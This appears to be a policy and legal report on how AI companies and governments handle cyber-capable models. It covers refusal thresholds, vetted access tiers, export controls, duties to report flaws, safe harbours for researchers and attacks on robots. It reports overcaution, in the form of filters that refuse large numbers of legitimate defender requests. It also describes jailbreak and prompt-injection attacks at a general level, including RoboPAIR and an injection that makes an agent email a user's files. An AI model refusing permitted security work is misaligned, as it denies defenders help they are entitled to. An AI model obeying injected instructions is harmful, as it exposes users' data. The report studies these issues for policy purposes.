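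| Block scores above | Attackers' requests missed | Defenders' requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 99 |
| 50 | 10 | 990 |
| 20 | 2 | 2,970 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 blocks 20 more requests from attackers and 891 more from defenders, or about 45 defender requests for each attacker request. Lowering it again to 20 blocks only eight more from attackers and another 1,980 from defenders, or about 248 for each. The second step might still be worth taking if a single successful attack could shut down a power grid, but it would be hard to justify if the attackers could get the same help from another model.

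Defenders also make up most of the people the classifier blocks, because there are so many of them. At the middle threshold, about 92 per cent of blocked requests come from defenders, even though the classifier allows 90 per cent of their requests.

Verification can ease the trade-off. If two thirds of the defenders' requests moved to a separate programme, the strictest threshold would refuse 990 of the rest, no more than the middle threshold refused before. The company would still miss only two of the attackers' requests, as long as no attacker got into the programme. The figure of 990 assumes that the requests that move are no riskier than those that stay. In practice they would probably be riskier, since people who do penetration testing have the most reason to apply, and moving them would reduce refusals even more.

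A refusal is less of a problem for a user who has an alternative. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, which is good enough for much routine work. But the blocks are still broad. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's public models "block most cyber work" and offers verified professionals a way around the blocks.

### How the two companies' programmes compare

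Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into that programme in October. The programme now has three tiers, Defense, Red Team and Specialized, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Higher tiers have fewer blocks but require stricter checks. Individuals can apply for the Defense tier, which covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Penetration testing requires the Red Team tier, which is open only to organisations. The five-person firm would therefore have to apply as a company, and a freelancer doing the same work would not be eligible.

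OpenAI has run its access tiers under the name Daybreak since August. Daybreak Blue is for general defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for advanced testing and vulnerability research.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
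| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval required |

Individuals over 18 can apply for Blue but, with a few exceptions, not for Red. Anthropic offers the same models in every tier and mainly varies how much it blocks, while OpenAI also reserves its strongest options for the higher tier. A lone researcher can therefore apply to use Mythos 5.1 with fewer blocks but has no equivalent way to get access to GPT-6.2 Astra.

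The gap between OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers was very wide when they began. In OpenAI's own test of how often its models would complete advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0 per cent. Blue removed the filters around the model, but this made little difference to these requests because OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse them. Blue users still benefited in more routine work that the filters had been interrupting. The test measured whether a model complied, not how good its answer was.

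GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is even more restricted. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a few approved customers could use it at first, because of fears that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. That protects against an agent moving from the hospital's network into someone else's, but not against a user who lies about having the hospital's permission.

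Both companies also help some defenders without giving them access to a model. Anthropic (2026) offered free, regular scans to open-source projects, whose maintainers receive the findings and proposed patches. OpenAI lets trained partners operate its models on behalf of customers, who receive only the result. The hospital could get help this way without being vetted itself. Someone else would choose what to look for, but this matters little to an organisation with no security researchers.

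### Who the programmes leave out

In July 2026 several researchers who look for exploitable flaws said the filters were driving people like them away. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports that Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, complained of inconsistent answers and limits that seemed to change from day to day, even inside the vetted programmes. He said serious researchers were moving to open-weight models such as China's GLM. An employee of a smartphone component maker that was outside Anthropic's programme said Anthropic's tools became almost useless once they detected security work.

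The strongest complaint is about which tasks companies treat as high-risk. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, pointed out that trying to exploit a bug may be the way to confirm that it is real and worth fixing. Antipov (2026) explains in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт* that a suspected flaw may turn out to be unreachable, or to matter only in a rare configuration. Researchers also need a working attack to check that a patch has fixed the flaw. A model that finds flaws but won't test them can leave its user with a long list of possible problems and no idea which to fix first.

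Secrecy is another reason to use a local model. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, finds the vetting programmes patronising, but he would keep the most sensitive work on local models anyway so that details of valuable flaws don't leak. Another researcher, Giuseppe Cali, uses AI only to understand code and build supporting tools. Begeek and Antipov relay mostly the same people's views, and neither gives a count of researchers who have switched. The accounts are good evidence that the filters obstruct some legitimate work, but they don't show how much. They also predate OpenAI's August tiers and Anthropic's October expansion, which may have helped organisations more than individual researchers.

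Nationality is another barrier. In June, the US government began to restore access to Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations, though hospitals and banks elsewhere run much of the same software. Anthropic has since opened applications for Mythos 5.1 more widely. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, warning that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". His warning proved too pessimistic, since the programmes have grown, but foreign defenders have good reason to worry about depending on a tool that another country's government can switch off.

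Mark Dowd, a security researcher, objects to large private companies deciding alone what counts as acceptable security work. Shevlane's 2022 proposal raised the same concern about centralised power. Published criteria and an independent appeal would partly address it, because rejected applicants could find out whether the company had followed its own rules.

Figures on who is given access are scarce. In April OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those numbers show the intended scale, but not how many people applied, how many OpenAI rejected or how long they waited. OpenAI tells applicants that approval is not automatic, even if they buy a contract, but gives no typical waiting time. If a company published its approval rates by country and size of organisation, outsiders could judge whether small defenders get a fair chance.

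Users can collect some of the missing data themselves. Talos' *The safety penalty*, named for the delay when guardrails meant for the general public interrupt a security team's work, advises teams to record how often their models refuse requests. If many teams pooled those records, they could compare companies and detect sudden changes. They would need to include the same test requests each month, because a rise in refusals might otherwise mean only that a team had taken on riskier work.

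### Giving defenders a head start

A company can also restrict a model temporarily, giving it to defenders first and the public later. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) modelled this choice as a game in *The Oracle's Gambit*. An AI company decides when to release a new model, and then a defender and an attacker race over the same software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install.

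Each side's chance of completing a step in a given week depends on the model it is using. A step with a weekly chance *p* of success takes 1/*p* weeks on average, so adding up the steps gives the average total time each side needs. The table applies this to a release of Claude Mythos Preview when the previous model was Claude Opus 4.6. It uses the researchers' estimates for a single flaw, with one week for shipping the patch.

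| Who has the new model | Attacker's exploit ready | Defender's patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Releasing the AI model to everyone speeds up both sides but roughly doubles the attacker's lead, from 1.5 weeks to 3.1. On average, only the defender-first release gets the patch out before the exploit is ready. These averages leave out the attacker's ability to work backwards from a shipped patch to the flaw, which the full model includes. In the full model, with two flaws at once, the best policy was to give defenders the new AI model 24 weeks before everyone else, which reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27.

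The order of release is a more reliable result than the 168 days. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start was only 84 days. The length also depends on how much delay costs the company, and Landolt and colleagues chose that cost from a range in which the best policy was neither immediate release nor the longest possible delay. They had no direct measurements of the weekly probabilities, so they had five experts simulated by GPT-5.1 estimate them from published tests. When they varied the estimates within the range of the simulated experts' disagreement, a head start was still best in 95 per cent of runs for the release of Mythos Preview.

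Project Glasswing gave selected partners this kind of head start. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reportedly used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before the AI model's public release, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. But the theoretical model assumes a single defender who always gets early access, and most software makers were not partners. Those left out get no head start and face better-equipped attackers once the AI model is public.

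Finding flaws faster is only part of defence. In the game, the outcome depended most on the chances of successfully writing and testing a patch. Anthropic acknowledged in October that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that the programme had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. An access programme may therefore achieve more if it also pays for people to test and install patches, especially at small open-source projects.

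### The limit set by open-weight models

Restricting access to a capable model gives defenders a head start only until attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues that open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones, and that attackers can make them more useful by removing their safety training and training them further on hacking. Skilled attackers will also avoid hosted models, where specialist teams might catch them. Saxe concludes that companies should make strong security capabilities widely available on hosted models, monitor for abuse and respond quickly, since defenders outnumber attackers and control the software under attack.

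The argument is strong against restrictions that last for years but weaker against a head start of a few months. If open-weight models are about five months behind, a 24-week head start is roughly as long as a restriction can usefully last. Saxe's claim that attackers avoid monitored models is only partly right. Boko Haram's members and the fraudster who used Gemini relied on commercial services, perhaps because these were easier to use or gave better answers. Restrictions on hosted models can hinder people like them, but do much less to stop a skilled group with its own computers.

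The developer of an open-weight model can't check who uses downloaded copies or withdraw access to them. Such models are also easier to manipulate and can lack oversight, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

A developer could still leave material about cyberattacks out of a model's training data. This would probably only partly weaken the model's hacking ability, because hacking also requires general skill at reading code, which customers want the model to have. After release, anyone with enough computing power could train the model on the missing material, which is the kind of added practice that Saxe describes.

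Independent researchers could measure how much data and money it takes to restore the lost skills. If restoring them cost a few hundred dollars, leaving the material out would stop only casual misuse, but if it cost millions, open-weight developers would have a good reason to leave it out.

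## What the law requires, permits and forbids

Access programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak bind only the people who sign up for them, while laws also bind everyone else. Most laws that affect knowledge of attacks were written for ordinary software or for goods crossing a border, and they often fit AI badly.

### Sending an attack abroad

The main international limit on sharing attack tools is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on a list of weapons and dual-use goods and control their export under national laws. In December 2013 they added tools for "intrusion software". Such software must both evade a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protective countermeasures, and either take or change data or divert a program from its normal course to run instructions from outside. The controls cover products for creating, delivering or commanding intrusion software and the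 know-how for developing it, but not the software itself.

Security researchers objected that explaining a flaw to a foreign vendor could count as exporting that know-how. Happe and colleagues write that the controls hindered routine work such as international bug bounties, and that after protests between 2015 and 2017 the US declined to adopt them as first written. In December 2017 the member countries exempted know-how exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or for responding to a cyber incident. A finder can therefore describe a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, but the exemption does not cover selling it to a broker. The US adopted its own version in 2022. EU Regulation 2021/821, which governs dual-use exports from the EU, contains the same controls and exemption.

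The definition predates chatbots, and a jailbreak fits it poorly. A paragraph of plain English is hard to call software. The countermeasures in the definition are ways to run code safely, such as isolating a program from the rest of the computer, whereas a chatbot's refusals and classifiers limit what it tells people. A jailbreak that produces forbidden text also takes no data from anyone. A prompt injection that makes an AI agent email its user's files to a stranger fits better, because it takes data and makes the agent follow outside instructions. A private program that generated such attacks might need an export licence, although a lawyer could argue that the injected text is not software.

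Export controls also exempt material in the public domain and basic scientific research, so they almost certainly don't cover a published paper on attacking AI, however dangerous it is. A researcher may need a licence to send an attack tool privately to a trusted colleague abroad, but generally doesn't need one to post the same tool publicly. Export law therefore does little to limit publication, and it may discourage the more careful practice of releasing material only on request.

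Export controls may cover a jailbroken model's answers even if they don't cover the jailbreak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that an AI model's output could count as controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop an item on the control list. On that theory, it could be illegal to send a chatbot's detailed instructions for making a controlled chemical to someone abroad.

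### The licence requirement for Fable 5

When the US government acted on Amazon's jailbreak in June 2026, it restricted the models but not the description of the jailbreak. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has often sent such letters about semiconductors going to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

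The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet it restricted foreign nationals from all countries. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models enabled. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

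Using a hosted model may not count as an export under US rules. Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, but someone who uses Fable 5 receives only answers, not the model's parameters or code. The Commerce Department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it has said that potential access to a technology is not a release.

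The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If that transfers the technology, giving someone access to the model could count as a release. However, engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the rules expressly exclude finished programs from this kind of export. The government's case therefore looks weak, at least for foreigners living in the US. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. That did not settle whether it had the power to impose them.

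Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It adds that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing of AI models. That disclaimer applies only to section 3, so it did not stop Commerce from using older export powers, and developers can't rely on it to prevent another such letter.

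### Duties to report flaws to a government

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Most of the rules start in December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report some flaws since 11 September 2026, when the reporting platform opened (cyberresilienceact.eu, *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting*, 2026). The duty also covers products that were already on the market, including those the manufacturer no longer supports (Addleshaw Goddard, *CRA reporting obligations*, 2026).

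A manufacturer must report a flaw once it learns of reliable evidence that a malicious person has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. It must also report severe security incidents. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, for an exploited flaw, a final report 14 days after a fix becomes available.

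Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act covers an AI product depends largely on where the software runs. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the European Commission's guidance of 27 July, under which the Act covers software that users download or install, but usually not software that runs remotely. A chatbot that people use only through a browser would therefore normally fall outside the Act, but the same company's phone app would fall within it. The Act also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs in order to work, so it would probably cover the model behind the app too. If the app relied on another company's model, the Act might not cover that model, because the app's maker did not design it.

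Open-weight models are downloaded software, but some may not be on the market in the legal sense. The guidance excludes free and open-source software if its publisher charges nothing for it and does not use it to make money in certain other ways. Other open-weight models may not qualify for this exception, because their licences restrict use or their developers share the parameters without the source code.

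The Act also covers some attacks on AI more clearly than others. If criminals use a prompt injection to steal messages through an assistant app, the developer clearly has something to report. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon does not obviously threaten the security of anyone's data or device. If a researcher finds either flaw before criminals do, the Act does not require the developer to report it, though anyone may do so voluntarily.

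The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident means actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Act's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines of between two and 15 days depending on the harm. A developer would probably have to report an attack that killed people if it learned that the attackers had relied on its jailbroken model. It would not have to report a universal jailbreak submitted to its bounty programme. Orrick notes that the Commission may later explain how the two Acts fit together.

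China's rules on flaws in "network products", in force since September 2021, are much broader. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Outsiders who find a flaw may choose whether to tell the ministry, but they may not normally publish it before there is a fix. They also may not share an unpublished flaw with any foreign organisation except the product's maker.

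It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw in a network product. If it does, a researcher in China who found a jailbreak that worked on both DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models could legally warn both companies, but not CERT/CC, which has coordinated this kind of case.

| Rule | What a company must report | First deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited flaws and severe security incidents | 24 hours | National response team and ENISA |
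| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious harm involving a model with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| China's 2021 rules | Flaws in network products, exploited or not | 2 days | Industry ministry |

### The objection to government stockpiles

The main objection to mandatory reporting is that it gives governments a stock of unfixed flaws. Intelligence agencies could use them, and attackers who broke into the government's records would get them all at once. China's rules are especially open to this objection because the ministry's platform passes reports to a centre run by the police ministry, and the company has no say in what happens next.

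The number of unfixed flaws the government knows about depends mostly on what triggers a report. Suppose companies learn of 1,000 flaws a month and take two months to fix each one. If they had to report every flaw, the government would know of about 2,000 unfixed flaws at any time. If they had to report only exploited flaws, the government would know of about 28, assuming attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of flaws, the share VulnCheck found for software in the first half of 2026. Attackers would already know of all 28, so a leak would add less danger.

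The EU also asks for little detail at first. According to ENISA, the early warning must name the product and the manufacturer, but describing the nature of the flaw is optional. The 72-hour notification covers only the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and the full description can wait for the final report. Governments therefore usually learn the class of an attack, but not the technique, before there is a fix. That is a good compromise for ordinary software. It may protect AI systems less, because the full description could be due while a reworded version of the attack still works.

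The national response team that receives a report normally passes it to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available. It may delay this on security grounds, and in exceptional cases ENISA receives only part of the information. According to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026), the duty may also increase pressure on companies to tell their customers and other governments. A company that has already informed European authorities would find it awkward not to tell the US government.

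Officials need some information about unfixed flaws, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. A duty to report only the most severe jailbreaks, leaving out the prompts, would give them earlier and better evidence without creating much of a stockpile of attacks.

### How the US decides whether to keep a flaw secret

US agencies that discover a flaw nobody else knows about are supposed to submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Representatives of several agencies weigh the danger to American users and companies against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations. They also consider how likely others are to find it and how the decision would affect relations with allies and industry. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the government tells the vendor. Otherwise, the government keeps it secret and reviews the decision later.

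The government published the charter for this process in 2017, but the charter is executive policy, not a law that a court could enforce. The National Security Agency, which has an interest in keeping some flaws secret, provides the secretariat. The government has reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it tends to disclose flaws.

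The charter of the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which federal agencies use to decide whether to disclose vulnerabilities, may not cover jailbreaks. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system, which could include a chatbot, but it excludes the misuse of a device's available features to make it operate in a non-standard way. An agency could argue that a jailbreak falls under this exclusion because the user only types text into a box designed for text. The agency could then keep the jailbreak secret without putting it through the process.

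Keeping AI flaws secret is probably harder to justify than keeping software flaws secret. RAND estimates that outsiders rarely rediscover software flaws, which supports the view that an agency can keep one secret for years at little risk. Others will probably find a jailbreak much sooner, and it may also work on the American models that the agency's own government uses. But the developer may be unable to fix the jailbreak fully, which would reduce the benefit of disclosure. The US could resolve the doubt about whether the charter covers attacks on AI models by adding them explicitly.

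### The clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the June executive order gave the Treasury, working with other agencies, 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". It launched as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026). The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it was already operating by that date. The White House (2026) said that the clearinghouse had begun to take in flaws and rank them by priority.

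Gold Eagle is meant to handle the large number of software flaws that people now find with AI. Several companies may scan the same program and report the same flaw, so Gold Eagle is meant to remove duplicates, check that the remaining flaws are real and get the most urgent ones fixed first. According to Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), it reports flaws to vendors through VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

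Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and the initiative cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) found experts who thought the government's promises were overblown but expected the initiative to provide some help with deciding what to patch first.

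There is no sign that Gold Eagle accepts reports of jailbreaks. The order refers only to "software vulnerabilities", and CISA's guidance describes Gold Eagle as handling "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", meaning reports of flaws found with AI, not flaws in AI. In June, Anthropic made separate promises to join the clearinghouse and to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks, which suggests it expected jailbreak reports to go elsewhere. Gold Eagle would presumably accept a report of an ordinary software bug in a chatbot company's product.

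Someone who finds a jailbreak can still report it to CERT/CC, which handled the two cross-company jailbreaks of 2025. Adding AI flaws to Gold Eagle should be technically simple, since it uses CERT/CC's VINCE platform. Reproducing the attacks and spotting duplicates would be harder, and even Google's staff find this difficult.

Companies also need to know that sharing a flaw will not expose them to lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects those that share information about cyber threats, and Wiley considers this protection important for anyone joining Gold Eagle. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, and without it participants would have to rely on contracts or government policies for protection. The order does not forbid an agency to exploit a reported flaw before the vendor fixes it, and the NSA's director had a role in setting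 up the clearinghouse. The government would give up little by publicly promising not to exploit flaws this way, and the promise might persuade more companies to take part.

### What protects researchers

In the US, the main criminal risk for people who look for flaws in AI systems is prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing a computer without authorization. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to test for or correct a security flaw and designed to avoid harm.

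That policy fairly clearly covers a researcher who shows that a prompt injection can expose a consenting user's data. It is less clear about a researcher who tests whether a chatbot will help build a weapon or whether it treats some users unfairly, because a company could say that neither is a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue and a state can still bring charges.

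The June executive order adds some uncertainty because Section 4 makes it a priority to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. The section is aimed at criminals and does not cancel the 2022 policy. But researchers have more reason than before to worry about prosecution if their AI agent goes beyond the hospital network it has permission to test and enters someone else's.

Copyright law leaves another gap. US law forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, with a long-standing exemption for good-faith security research. In 2024 researchers asked for a similar exemption for studying bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office recommended against it, largely because it thought the researchers' real obstacle was companies' terms of service rather than copyright law. That reasoning is plausible, but the obstacle remains,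 because a company can close the account of anyone who breaks its terms.

HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, launched in January 2026, is meant to fill these gaps by contract. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers who face claims from third parties. A company's authorisation also helps protect researchers from prosecution, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act targets unauthorised access.

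The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. Suppose a shop adopts the safe harbour for a customer service chatbot that runs on an outside developer's model. The shop can permit a researcher to attack its chatbot, but it can't stop the developer from closing the researcher's account or suing. The researcher needs permission from both, and may not know who the developer is.

Definitions of good faith can also conflict with what developers need to know. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's policy for flaws in its information systems lets researchers do only the minimum needed to prove that a flaw exists. If a company applied that rule to jailbreaks, a researcher would have to stop after one harmful answer, which isn't enough to judge how broadly or reliably the jailbreak works. A better rule would let researchers run an agreed set of tests and require them to keep the answers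 private.

Governments have encouraged safe harbours without requiring them. US guidelines on vulnerability disclosure from July 2026 recommend that organisations assure good-faith researchers they will not face action under hacking laws, CPO Magazine reports. The EU code of practice goes further, committing developers that sign it not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators they give access to, provided the evaluators avoid harm and follow the developer's disclosure policy. That policy can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The deadline is useful, but it does not cover hobbyists whom no developer has accepted as evaluators.

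*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten bills from seven US states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. All ten regulate large developers. None creates an offence for researchers or a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses a frontier model. The review is about people who use AI to test other software, so it concerns attacks made with AI more than attacks on AI systems.

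Disclose.io argues that the harm to research is indirect. Most of the bills require developers to plan for cyberattacks that could cause mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, far more harm than any authorised test would cause. But to reduce that risk, a developer may block the skills needed for such an attack, many of which penetration testers also need. Disclose.io presents this as an inference and acknowledges that companies were refusing requests involving these skills before the bills were drafted. The new laws may therefore have little effect on refusals, though they give companies another reason not to relax them.

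The laws and bills also differ in how their wording treats authorised testing. A Michigan bill refers to a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and does not mention whether the system's owner agreed to it. California's law and several like it cover conduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, which excludes work that a person directs but might include an automated scanner on an authorised job. Connecticut's definition is the best of them because it covers only access that is unauthorised or exceeds what the owner allowed, but it does not stop a developer from treating an authorised test as misuse.

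A law that forbade this would need limits, because a developer can't be obliged to help everyone who claims to be a researcher. Legislators could protect people from lawsuits and account bans if they test within stated rules and report what they find, while leaving developers free to refuse any particular request. That would protect someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to report the flaw, without giving criminals a right to an answer.

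## Robots, vehicles and drones

Embodied AI is AI that acts through a physical machine such as a robot, car or drone. The machine carries out the model's decisions directly, whereas a jailbroken chatbot's instructions cause harm only if a person follows them. An attack on embodied AI can cause a collision, and the people injured may never have agreed to have the machine near them. The flaws can also be harder to fix than those in a hosted chatbot, because they may be in thousands of machines that their owners rarely update.

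### How a failure reaches the physical world

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an embodied system as a loop in which the machine observes its surroundings, forms a picture of the world, makes a plan, turns the plan into motor commands and then observes the result. An error at one step changes what the machine observes next, so a small mistake can grow as the machine moves.

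| Layer | What it does | What a failure could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Detect objects, sounds and position | A car misses a stop sign, or a drone loses track of where it is |
| AI model | Interprets the scene and chooses what to do | A robot accepts a harmful instruction or goes to the wrong target |
| Control software | Turns decisions into movement and enforces limits | A heavy machine moves with its collision avoidance switched off |
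| Radio links | Connect the machine to its operator and to other machines | A stranger steers the robot, or its operator cannot stop it |
| Cloud service | Manages accounts, updates and remote commands | One flaw exposes the cameras or controls of many machines at once |

In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write that each ability added to a machine brings new ways for it to fail. An attacker can fool a simple face-recognition door only through its camera. A robot that also plans, moves and remembers can go wrong at any of those stages, and a false memory could make it repeat unsafe behaviour long after the attack.

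Someone who finds a flaw needs to know where the failure starts to decide whom to tell. Liu and colleagues classify an attack by the first part of the system it compromises, not by the resulting movement. If a robot's camera reads a malicious sign correctly but the robot treats the words as an order, the fault is in how the robot handles the text. The model's developer could train the model to ignore such text. The robot's maker could limit the damage by keeping collision avoidance out of the model's control, and whoever combined the two could restrict which actions the model may request. The finder may therefore have to report one flaw to three companies, each responsible for a different repair.

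### Who holds the knowledge

University laboratories publish most of the research on fooling the AI models in these machines. Independent hackers have found many of the flaws in the products themselves, but they usually need to own one. According to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), security researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on a humanoid robot that costs roughly $20,000. Jailbreaking a chatbot may require only a free account. Price probably keeps some hobbyists from hacking expensive robots, but it is less of a barrier for robot vacuum cleaners.

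Makers know their own designs best and can see which machines have installed an update. Some have begun inviting outsiders to report flaws. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot released its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026) on 4 September, a week before the EU began requiring makers to report exploited flaws. UBTECH's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a goal of releasing patches within 90 days of confirming a flaw. Neither policy shows how quickly the company repairs robots in practice.

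The car industry has had longer to organise. Carmakers formed the Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Auto-ISAC) in 2015 to exchange confidential information about threats and flaws. The security company VicOne also built AutoVulnDB, a public database of vehicle flaws, with the research group ASRG and opened it to contributions from outside researchers. A confidential group can warn its members before a fix exists. Small suppliers and independent researchers who are not members can still use the public database.

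Armed forces know a great deal about stopping drones. Both sides in Ukraine jam radio links and satellite navigation, and both have turned to drones that can complete part of a flight without an operator. That makes the drone's sensors and AI model more attractive targets. An army that finds a way to mislead an enemy's drone has good reason to keep the method secret, even if civilian drones share the weakness.

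### What the research covers

Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to 15 August 2026. Fifty of the attacks directly involve a large AI model that helps control a machine. Most of the rest concern the surrounding software and networks. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined 96 papers on security and privacy after screening 290 candidates. Liu and colleagues started from an earlier review of the same field, and the two collections overlap, so their totals should not be added.

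Researchers have mostly studied attacks that mislead a machine's perception or interfere with the actions its model outputs. They have studied attacks on memory, networking and communication between robots much less. Liu and colleagues caution that the number of papers measures academic interest, not the likelihood of an attack. The product flaws hackers disclosed in 2026 support that warning, since many were in the network connections and cloud services that this literature largely neglects.

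Much of the research would also need more work to become a usable attack. In their survey, Li and colleagues list 29 attacks on machine vision, of which 15 are digital (they alter the image data) and 14 are physical (they alter something in front of the camera). For the physical attacks, the survey lists real-world data for four, a simulator or game engine for five, and collections of existing images for five. Those entries describe the data the researchers used, so some of the last ten may also have involved trials with real objects.

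Twenty of the 29 attacks assume the attacker has full access to the model. That is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but a criminal would seldom have such access to the model in a stranger's car. The assumption is more realistic for open-weight models, since anyone can examine a copy. For now, someone who wants to misuse a robot would probably find it easier to exploit an ordinary software flaw than to reproduce most of these experiments.

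### When the model accepts a harmful command

The best-known early demonstration of a jailbreak attack on robots was RoboPAIR, which Alexander Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published in 2024. It automated the search for jailbreaks that make a robot act dangerously. Gong and colleagues report that it worked on robots controlled by language models, including the wheeled Clearpath Jackal and the four-legged Unitree Go2. Robey's team told the robots' manufacturers and leading AI companies about their findings before releasing the work, as someone who found a chatbot jailbreak would.

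Safety tests for a robot need to cover its actions as well as what its model says. Liu and colleagues cite another project, BadRobot, that drew attention to a mismatch between a model's verbal refusals and the safety of its actions. A company that checks only the text could conclude that a fix works when the robot still acts unsafely.

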